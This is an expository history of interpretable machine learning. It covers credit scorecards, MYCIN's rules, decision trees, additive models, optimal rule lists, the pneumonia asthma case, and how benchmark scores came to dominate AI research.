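# How machine learning moved from interpretable-by-design models to explaining black boxes

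## What makes a model readable, opaque or explained

In machine learning, programs derive rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. The result is a model, a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Some models are short enough for a person to check by hand, but others contain thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody can follow how they turn an input into an output. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, the field's main effort shifted from readable models to large neural networks, and a separate line of research developed to explain those networks after they were trained.

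### One loan, decided three ways

A homeowner applies for a line of credit, and the lender wants to know how likely she is to default. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) published a five-line scorecard for this decision. Their software learned it from past loans.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| No value on record for the last credit inquiry | −4 |
| Last credit inquiry less than a month ago | +2 |
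| 12 or fewer accounts in good standing | +2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or lower | +3 |
| External risk estimate of 79 or lower | +3 |

An applicant with no value for inquiries gets both the +2 and the −4, because the data set codes the missing value as −8, which is also below one month. A score of 0 points means a 13.2% risk of default, 5 points means 50.0%, 8 points means 75.5%, and the maximum of 10 points means 86.8%. These figures follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 5)/m)), where s is the score and m is a scaling constant, about 2.66 for this card. Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds of default by roughly 1.46.

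Suppose another lender looked at the applicant's file this month, she has 20 accounts in good standing, and her external risk estimate is 68. She scores 2 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 8 points, which corresponds to a risk of 75.5%, so a lender who declines anyone above 50% turns her down. She can redo the sum herself and see how different inputs would have changed the result. Without the recent inquiry, she would have had 6 points and a risk of 59.3%, which is still too high. With an estimate of 75 instead of 68, her risk would have been exactly 50%, low enough not to be declined.

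The lender could give the same application to a neural network. A network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, puts the sum through a simple curved function and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. A network with 23 inputs and two inner layers of 100 units each is small by current standards, but it has 12,601 adjustable numbers. It too returns a risk, say 75%. Anyone who has the file can repeat every multiplication, but doing so will not give a short explanation of why the answer was 75% and not 40%. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports tests of networks with two, four and eight layers on this kind of loan data, and counts fully connected networks among the models too complex to draw.

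In the third version, the network decides and the refusal letter lists reasons, such as "recent credit inquiry" and "low external risk estimate". A separate procedure produces that list after training, for example by changing the inputs slightly and recording how the output changes. Consumers already get something similar with their credit scores. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes a person who is praised for using little of her available credit and warned that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Both notices may be accurate about the score, but she still cannot tell whether to open another account because she does not know how the two effects compare in size.

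Readable models can also come with lists of reasons. The lending model that the same paper proposes groups the features into ten small scores and combines them, and its builders can list the conditions that added most to any applicant's total. In one demonstration case, the list includes an average account age of 48 months or less. These conditions are terms in the model's own sum, but an applicant who saw only the letter could not tell the list from one that a separate procedure had estimated.

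### What the models learn from

The loan records come from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which released them for a public competition in 2018. They cover about 10,000 applications from real homeowners. Each record has 23 features (the facts a model may use) and one outcome, whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments during the first 24 months. About half did. The records a model learns from are its training data.

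A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so researchers test the model on records held out from training. In the lending study, they split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for testing. A model's error rate is the share of held-out cases it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

A low error rate is evidence that a model has found regularities that carry over to further records of the same kind, but it doesn't show which regularities the model has found. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traced the demand for interpretability to the gap between a model's test score and what people want from the model in use. The later journal version gives an example. If the only orange objects in a collection of pictures are basketballs, a classifier may learn to label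 everything orange a basketball. It will be accurate on held-out pictures from the same collection but will mislabel other orange objects, such as pumpkins.

Loan records are structured data, tables whose columns already mean something to people. As *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) points out, each of the 23 features is interpretable by itself, so the learning algorithm does not have to construct a representation. Raw data, such as pixels, sound or text, do not come with such features. A photograph reaches the model as a grid of brightness values, and no single pixel means much alone. The model has to build up edges and shapes before it can recognise a dog, so a five-line scorecard over pixels would be useless.

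### Interpretable by design, black box, post-hoc explanation

A model is interpretable by design when its builders restrict its form so that a person can follow how it computes its output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the right restriction depends on the field. For tabular data it is often sparsity, which means using few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A lender may also require that a longer credit history never raise the predicted risk, a constraint called monotonicity. Rudin describes a spectrum from models whose variables a person can understand all together to models with one or two light constraints.

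Lipton divides the idea differently, according to what a person is supposed to understand. A model is "simulatable" if someone can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is "decomposable" if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. "Algorithmic transparency" concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution. The loan scorecard is simulatable, but it is a little less decomposable than it looks, because the card does not show how the external risk estimate was calculated. Transparency also depends on a model's size as well as its type. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

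Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box. One is a model too complicated for anyone to follow, as deep networks usually are, and the other is a model its owner keeps secret. Secrecy can make even a simple model a black box, as credit scoring shows. FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, and according to Lipton its technical report gives interpretability as one reason. But the exact calculation behind a consumer's score is proprietary, so the consumer can't see it.

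Opacity from complexity causes different problems than opacity from secrecy. Outsiders can at least see which variables go into a complicated public model and study its parts, but they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple secret one. Rudin adds that secrecy encourages complexity, because competitors could easily reconstruct a secret model with only a few terms.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure computes after training. One common form is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one's outputs. Another is feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its share in the prediction. Lipton also counts written justifications, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases as post-hoc explanations. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model actually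 computes.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to the approximate models used in physics. Newton's laws are accurate enough for most engineering but fail at very large and very small scales, and engineers know roughly where. A surrogate fitted around one loan applicant may likewise be reliable for people much like her and misleading for everyone else, but rejected applicants seldom learn where it stops being reliable.

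### Explaining the model and explaining the world

All of these accounts, including the scorecard's own arithmetic, describe the model and may not hold for borrowers. The scorecard adds two points for a recent credit inquiry, but this does not mean that inquiries cause people to default. People who need money urgently may apply to several lenders in the same month. Liu and colleagues warn against reading their scorecards causally.

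Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the weather to show that a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Wet ground today helps predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, but wetting the ground would not make it rain. A perfectly faithful explanation of a forecasting model that relied on wet ground would correctly give it a large weight.

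The difference matters in practice for an applicant. Lipton observes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This can raise their score from the model without changing their ability to repay.

### The dispute over definitions

Researchers do not agree on how to use "interpretable" and "explainable". Rudin sharply distinguishes "interpretable" models, which people can follow directly, from "explainable" ones, which are black boxes with a separate account attached. Many others do not make this distinction. Mittelstadt and colleagues write "interpretability (or explainability)" as one concept. Molnar and colleagues treat "explainable AI" as another name for interpretable machine learning, and list linear regression and surrogate models in the same catalogue of methods. Vilone and Longo (2020) searched for both terms in their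 review of about 350 articles, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and sorted the results as one literature. Readers therefore have to check whether "an interpretable model" means a short scorecard or a network with a list of reasons attached.

The meaning of "explanation" is also contested. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers adopted a word that already had a fairly definite meaning in law, philosophy and the social sciences. They cite a finding that no paper on one curated reading list in explainable AI drew on social-science work about explanation. Rudin would call approximations of black boxes "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

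Researchers also have no agreed measure of interpretability. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the term had no formal technical meaning, and that claims about it risked being quasi-scientific. *Trust in AI* (2022) still attributes the difficulty of measuring progress to the lack of consensus definitions. Rudin is less troubled by this because she thinks interpretability differs between fields, much as accuracy does, and accuracy also has a dozen competing measures. But measures of accuracy check predictions against known outcomes, and as Molnar and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the correct explanation of a model looks like. Researchers instead use quantities they can compute, such as sparsity or fidelity, or run experiments with human users.

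People want different things when they ask for interpretability. Lipton lists five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. In the loan case, a bank manager may want to know whether the model fails on applicants whom an experienced officer would have judged correctly, and whether it will stay accurate in a recession that the training data do not cover. An economist may hope for clues about why people default. The loan officer wants information to use alongside her own, and a few similar past cases might be enough, even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. A regulator has to find out whether race influences the outcome, and the applicant needs reasons specific enough to contest. No single property of a model serves all of these people, so the journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* asks anyone who claims interpretability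 to first define the term specifically.

### A short chronology

In the 1970s programmers wrote expert systems, collections of if-then rules, by hand, and the earliest explanation research that Vilone and Longo found was for a program that helped doctors make diagnoses. Statisticians then contributed readable models that learn from data: decision trees, with the CART algorithm of 1984, and additive models, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1986. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of many small models and are much harder to read, followed with boosting in 1990 and random forests in 2001. In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Molnar and colleagues date the boom in explanation research to about 2015, based on search traffic and paper counts, and the widely used methods LIME and SHAP appeared in 2016 and 2017. Work on regression and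 rule-based models continued throughout. By 2024 interest had moved to systems such as ChatGPT, and Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described the current question as how these huge generative networks work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer it by working out the computations inside a trained network.

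## How rule-based, sparse and additive models are built to be read

### Rules written by hand

The expert systems of the 1970s were readable because people had written every rule in them. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. In English, its Rule 009 reads roughly: if the gram stain of the organism is negative and the organism is a coccus (a round bacterium), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which records how strongly the experts believed the conclusion when both conditions hold.

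Doctors could question MYCIN while it ran. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints Rule 037. The organism already meets three of the rule's conditions, since it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives 0.8 evidence that the organism belongs to a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to ask where a fact came from. For the organism's use of oxygen, the program prints the rule that concluded it. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor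 had answered.

These commands work because MYCIN records each consultation as a tree, with each goal placed below the rule that needed it. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. The programmers built all the rules from about 60 building blocks and gave each block an English template, so the program can translate any rule without a separate description of it. The explanation is faithful because the doctor reads a translation of the rule that ran.

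The feature started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a RULE command at first printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that printing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician, and the command did so by the time of the first journal article in 1973. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

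A printed rule still left out the medical reason behind it. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules condensed models of disease that the program did not contain, which made the rules harder to understand and modify. Students had the most difficulty because they did not already know the medicine. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but decided more than a decade later that it showed representations of what three particular doctors knew.

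Hand-written rules also took a lot of work. By the mid-1970s the team was spending much of its time refining the knowledge base, and it brought in a clinical pharmacist to help. Learning algorithms offered a way around this work, and by the 1980s, in Bau's account, machine learning had become too useful to avoid. But a learned rule has no author who can explain what it is based on. If a rule looks odd, someone has to use the data and knowledge of the field to work out why the algorithm found it.

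### Trees grown one split at a time

A decision tree is a series of questions, usually about one feature each, and every answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Ambulance crews memorise a hand-made tree called START, which sorts casualties by urgency in seconds. CART, an algorithm introduced in 1984, builds such trees from data.

CART starts with all the training cases in one group and searches for the question that best separates the outcomes. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini formula, G = 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group with outcome k. For 100 borrowers, half of whom defaulted, G = 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the highest value possible with two outcomes. A group with a single outcome has G = 0. Suppose 40 of the borrowers had a recent credit inquiry and 30 of those defaulted, compared with 20 of the other 60. The two groups have G = 0.375 and G = 0.444,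 and their average, weighted by size, is 0.417, so splitting on this question lowers G by 0.083. CART tries every feature and every threshold, keeps the question that lowers G the most, and repeats the search inside each new group.

If nothing stops this process, the tree memorises its training data. Pruning removes branches that add too little accuracy to justify their size, which also keeps the tree short enough to read.

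The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the split with the largest immediate gain and never revises it. Suppose borrowers default when they have a new job or a new address but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either variable alone leaves two groups in which half the borrowers default, so G does not fall. Because neither split gives CART a gain, it may split on something irrelevant instead, although a tree that used both variables would make no mistakes.

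Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that CART does not optimise any overall objective, though she cannot imagine what else anyone could have done on a 1984 computer. Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and later invented random forests, which combine many trees. Rudin replies that he had graded CART, not trees in general. CART's greedy search may miss a better tree of the same size.

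### Few terms and small whole numbers

Linear models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The arithmetic is simple, but Molnar and colleagues note that a linear model with hundreds of features is no longer easy to interpret. One remedy is the lasso, which trains the model to minimise its prediction error plus λ Σ |wⱼ|, where the wⱼ are the weights and λ controls the strength of the penalty. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes their features from the model. Scorecards also round the remaining weights to small whole numbers, so that people can add up the points in their heads.

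Rounding a model's weights carelessly can do damage. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) re-examined a scorecard that other researchers had proposed for New York police officers deciding whether to frisk someone for a weapon. The other researchers began with a regression on 7,705 variables, reduced these to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights. A suspicious object scored 3 points, a suspicious bulge 1, and sights or sounds of criminal activity 1. An officer would frisk anyone whose total reached a fixed threshold.

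With a threshold of 3, the bulge and the sights and sounds can never matter, because together they add up to only 2. Whole-number totals also leave few thresholds to choose from. When Angelino and colleagues tested the card, a threshold of 1 meant frisking in over 30% of the recorded stops, while any threshold of 2 or more found less than 25% of the weapons. Their own short rule lists found at least 40% of the weapons on average while frisking in well under 25% of the stops. Later scorecard software, including the program that produced the loan card in the previous section, chooses the whole numbers as part of training.

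### One curve for each feature

In a linear model every extra year of age must change the score by the same amount. Rudin writes that she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model for which this is appropriate. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve for one feature. The reader finds the patient's value on each curve, adds the heights to β₀ to get the log odds, and converts the total into a probability with the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

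The classic way to find the curves is backfitting, which Breiman and Jerome Friedman published in 1985. It starts with rough curves, such as flat ones. To improve the curve for age, it subtracts the other curves' predictions from the outcome and fits a smooth curve to the remainder against age. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing.

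Boosted additive models build each curve from a large number of very small decision trees. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues restricted each tree to a single feature and trained it on the errors left by earlier trees. Adding up all the trees for age, for example, gives a single stepped curve. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the data and averaged the results, which made the curves more stable and showed how uncertain each part was. Smooth curves fitted to the same hospital data missed some of this detail, and their accuracy was closer to that of a plain linear model.

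A sum of separate curves cannot represent two features that change each other's effect. In the hospital data, cancer raised the risk of death most for the youngest adults, while for patients without cancer the risk rose with age. Caruana and colleagues therefore fitted the single curves first, looked for pairs of features that explained the remaining errors, and added the most useful pairs. A reader can view each pair as a heat map with one feature on each axis. The open-source package InterpretML provides these models under the name "explainable boosting machines". Neural additive models are similar but use a small neural network to produce each curve.

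### Optimal rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. The first condition that fits the case decides the prediction, and a default at the end covers everyone else. Earlier algorithms mostly built such lists greedily, much as CART builds trees. Angelino and colleagues wrote a program called CORELS that finds the best list and proves that no better one exists, given a fixed menu of conditions. "Best" means the lowest value of

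R = error + λK

where error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is the price of one rule. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that the penalty on length also limits overfitting, the tendency to memorise training data.

With 1,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, each rule adds 0.01 to R, as much as ten errors would, so a further rule is worth including only if it removes more than ten errors. If it removes 12, R falls by 0.012 and rises by 0.01, a net drop of 0.002. If it removes only eight, R increases and the rule is left out.

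The program cannot try every list. One of its main experiments had about 122 conditions to choose from, which already allows some 1.8 million ordered lists of three. Instead, the program discards whole families of lists at once, a method known as branch and bound. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and 330 errors, so R = 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. If another pair of rules alone misclassifies 345 people, any list that begins with that pair scores at least 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365, because later rules cannot undo those mistakes. The program can skip all of these lists. The search ends when every list has been either checked or ruled out.

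CORELS produced the following list from the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether someone will face a new charge within two years.

```
if   age is 18–20 and sex is male            predict yes
else if age is 21–23 and prior offences 2–3  predict yes
else if more than 3 prior offences           predict yes
else                                         predict no
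```

A man of 19 with no prior offences meets the condition on the first line, so the list predicts a new charge and skips the remaining lines. A woman of 40 with three prior offences fails the age conditions on the first two lines. The third line requires more than three prior offences, so she fails that too, and the default predicts no new charge. One more offence would have reversed the prediction. Readers may well object to a rule that flags a young man with a clean record but not a woman with three offences, and they can do so without any software.

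Rudin remarks that the list looks like a rule of thumb made up without data. On these records, CORELS lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary tool that American courts use. When the researchers let the program use race as a condition, none of the optimal lists included it. The lists could still treat racial groups unevenly, because age and criminal record differ between those groups in the data.

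The proof of optimality covers only the training data and the conditions the list was allowed to use. The researchers chose the age bands, and each condition could combine at most two facts. A better list might exist with different bands, and a list that is optimal on past cases can still do worse on new ones.

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that the plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home with antibiotics. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, training them on 9,847 patients and testing them on 4,352 others.

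Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide because about 11% of the patients died, so a useless model that predicted survival for everybody would have been right 89% of the time. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) note in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support* that maximising accuracy need not give a model the error rates that a particular field requires. Cooper and colleagues measured how many errors a model made among the patients it predicted would survive, for different sizes of that group. A hospital that wanted to send a third of its patients home could then see how safe that third would be.

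Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Caruana and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one data set the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another the gap was about 0.02.

The project also tested a program that learned rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without that care.

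The team inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern, though nobody demonstrated it. They reasoned that a more accurate model trained on the same kind of data was unlikely to have missed it. The inference is plausible, since logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight. The researchers knew how to repair this fault, for instance by leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data, but they worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home too, and no one would notice from its weights. So the team decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, where anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

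The decision had a drawback, because a less accurate model also misjudges patients. In a later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) concluded that it was important to seek the highest possible predictive performance. Caruana also co-wrote that paper.

Two decades after the original study, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed one of its data sets with boosted additive models. The data set included 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, and recorded 46 features for each patient. They also used the same methods to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

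| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairwise terms scored highest on the pneumonia data, though all the models scored within a narrow range. The comparison did not include a neural network. The team reports that the earlier neural network had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so the additive model probably recovered most of that difference without clearly exceeding it.

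The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. A patient's score starts at a baseline log odds of about −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. An age of 86 adds 0.35, which on its own raises the risk to about 14%, while an age under 50 subtracts 0.27 and lowers it to about 8%. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Doctors could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term is centred on zero, so deleting one does not change the average score.

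The curves also revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive treatment. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and 91% of patients turned out to have a recorded rate of zero. Whoever compiled the data had entered zero for every normal or missing measurement, and nobody in the file had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Retirement or a change of insurance might explain the jump at 67, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out an artefact.

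A test score cannot confirm that the asthma repair was right. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the unrepaired model would probably score slightly better on them. The argument for the change depends on medical knowledge, and the readable model let a doctor see where to apply that knowledge.

### Where these models fail

The readmission model in the table is readable only in a weaker sense. Each patient had 3,956 features and the model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues used three patients as examples, listing the six terms that added most to each one's risk. They argue that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. A short list may be enough to discuss one prediction with a doctor, but it helps much less in finding another problem like the asthma rule, which could be in any of the 4,000 terms.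 Caruana and colleagues concede that experts cannot examine that many terms carefully.

Correlated inputs make even small models harder to interpret, because training can divide a shared effect between them in different ways. One patient in the readmission study had been an inpatient 40 times in all, 19 times in the past year, 10 times in six months and 4 times in three months. Four separate curves for these counts added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log odds, which together triple the odds of readmission. A new admission would move the patient along all four curves at once, so no single curve gives its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would also change the curves of correlated features that stayed in. Deleting the asthma term may therefore leave some of its effect in the terms for conditions such as wheezing or chronic lung disease.

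Finding the best small model can take far more computation than training a large one. The number of possible trees or lists grows exponentially with their length, which is why the algorithms of the 1980s used greedy searches. CORELS makes short lists practical, but its running time rises quickly when users allow longer ones. On one set of police stops, with 46 conditions, it took 0.6 seconds at λ = 0.04, where the best list had two rules. At λ = 0.01, the best list had three rules and the search took 70 seconds, nearly all of it to prove that no better list existed. At λ = 0.0025, the lists had six to ten rules and the search took about 27 minutes. Rudin reports that newer programs find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

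Trees, scorecards and additive curves need columns that already mean something, so faster search does not help with raw data. Bau notes that by the late 1990s, as the internet supplied far more data, researchers who favoured decision trees for modelling language were reporting worse results from them than from n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences.

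## How test scores became the measure of progress

Researchers could tell that decision trees modelled language worse than n-grams only by testing both and comparing the scores. Such comparisons gradually became the standard way to judge work in machine learning. An organiser, often a funder, publishes a benchmark, which is a shared task with fixed data and a fixed scoring method. Research groups compete on cases their models have not seen, and the ranking influences which papers get published and which groups get funding.

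### One task, one score

A benchmark has four components, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*: a prediction problem, a standard data set split into training and evaluation cases, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. A model receives a picture and must return a digit from 0 to 9. Each group may train its model on the training pictures however it likes, but it reports its result on the evaluation pictures. The score is an average error:

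error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of evaluation cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this penalty, the score is the error rate.

The test score estimates how well the model would do on an endless supply of similar pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions that make the estimate sound: the test cases played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 cases and an error of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so a rival model with an error of 9.5% may have done better only by chance.

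The formula uses only the model's answers, so a five-line scorecard and a network with 12,601 adjustable numbers get the same score if they give the same answers. A group that spends a year making its model readable can describe that work in its paper, but the work doesn't change its place on the leaderboard. Even the table of pneumonia results in the previous section has a column for each prediction task but none for whether a doctor could find the asthma term.

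### From speech recognition to the rest of the field

DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for much of the early work on AI, and for decades it had no test scores to judge that work by. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes grants of two to three million dollars a year to leading groups at three universities, with few conditions. Program managers in the 1980s often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the research. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they looked for clues in the speakers' body language and perspiration.

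John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, attacked research on language for promising too much. He wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966 and a harsher letter on speech recognition in 1969. He thought speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for "turning water into gasoline" did. Koch and Peterson believe that his criticism largely ended funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one speech project in the early 1970s.

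In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team with the most correct words would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unobserved states and learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. The hidden Markov model won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams joined.

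Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the contests did more to change minds than years of argument had. The measure was crude because it gave trivial and vital words equal weight, and systems earned no credit for having rules that a linguist could inspect.

Outside speech research, the habit spread mostly through free data. In 1987 David Aha and fellow students at the University of California, Irvine, started an online archive, the UCI repository. A researcher with a new algorithm could download a dozen small tables about patients, votes or soybean diseases and compare error rates with published ones. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), researchers hope that benchmark data stand in for real tasks, so that they can make progress before trying a method where mistakes have serious consequences. The archive published the answers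 along with the cases, so only researchers' own discipline kept them from training on the cases they used for evaluation.

Conferences then began to host their own contests, and companies sponsored some of them. Koch and Peterson report that a record score eventually became necessary for publication at the major machine learning venues, though not sufficient. Papers had once included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Tables with the best score in bold largely replaced these curves, so papers were less likely to show the advantage of a method that needed little data.

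### Three eras of AI research

Koch and Peterson divide the history of AI research into three eras. From the 1950s to 1987, rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle the question. From 1987 to 2011, benchmarks let researchers make progress on particular tasks without agreeing on what intelligence was. After 2012, researchers found that larger neural networks trained on more data kept scoring best, and most of the field turned to building them, which Koch and Peterson say produced a "monoculture".

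*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the work, describes benchmarking and deep learning as "an intricate symbiosis". Large networks were unusually good at the one thing benchmarks measured, and their opacity made it harder for reviewers to assess them in any other way. A reviewer can check whether the rules in a rule list make sense, but has little besides the score to go on when judging a network with millions of weights. Each success for networks therefore made the field more dependent on benchmarks.

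Koch and Peterson conducted 45 interviews, including some with the officials who introduced the contests, and read the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues for keywords related to five approaches. Publications on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while those on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

These counts show clearly when benchmarks took over, but not why. They begin in 1993, six years after the first speech contest, so they cannot show how the field changed when benchmarks arrived. The causal argument relies mainly on the interviews and archives, and some of the interviewees had built the system they were describing.

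Benchmarks alone do not seem to have displaced readable models. Decision trees were fashionable in the early 1990s, when benchmarks were already spreading, and several kinds of model then coexisted for about two decades. During that time, data were scarce and computers slow, so all of them were reasonably competitive on accuracy, and researchers could choose a readable model without falling far behind.

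*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), describes how support vector machines drew researchers away from neural networks in the late 1990s by scoring better on benchmarks. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Researchers consistently preferred high scores, and which models benefited depended on the data and computers of the day.

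### Breiman's case for accuracy

Statisticians debated the change openly when Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that his profession cared too little about prediction. Most statisticians, he wrote, assume a formula for how nature produced the data, estimate its weights and then interpret them. He put 98% of the profession in this "data modeling" culture and said the other 2% treat nature's process as unknown and judge a model by its predictions on test cases. He gave no source for these percentages, and Brad Efron of Stanford replied that the prediction culture there was "a lot bigger than 2%".

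Breiman's main complaint was that people trusted readable models without checking them. He described a study of university salaries that used gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The weight for gender was statistically significant, and readers accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. But a weight describes the model, and if the model fits the world badly, the conclusion may be wrong. In a simulation Breiman ran, the standard tests of fit did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. He therefore wanted statisticians to report errors on held-out data.

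Breiman saw value in readable models. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree of court delays, in which one branch identified a slow district. As he was leaving, he heard one judge say he had known "those guys" were dragging their feet. But Breiman thought that trees predicted only moderately well, so he developed the random forest. This method grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a random resample of the training cases, and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The trees then vote. Because they make different mistakes, the majority is right more often than a typical tree.

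| Data set | Cases | Error of single tree (%) | Error of forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass fragments | 214 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Printed letters | 20,000 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 9,298 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Space shuttle | 58,000 | 0.062 | 0.007 |

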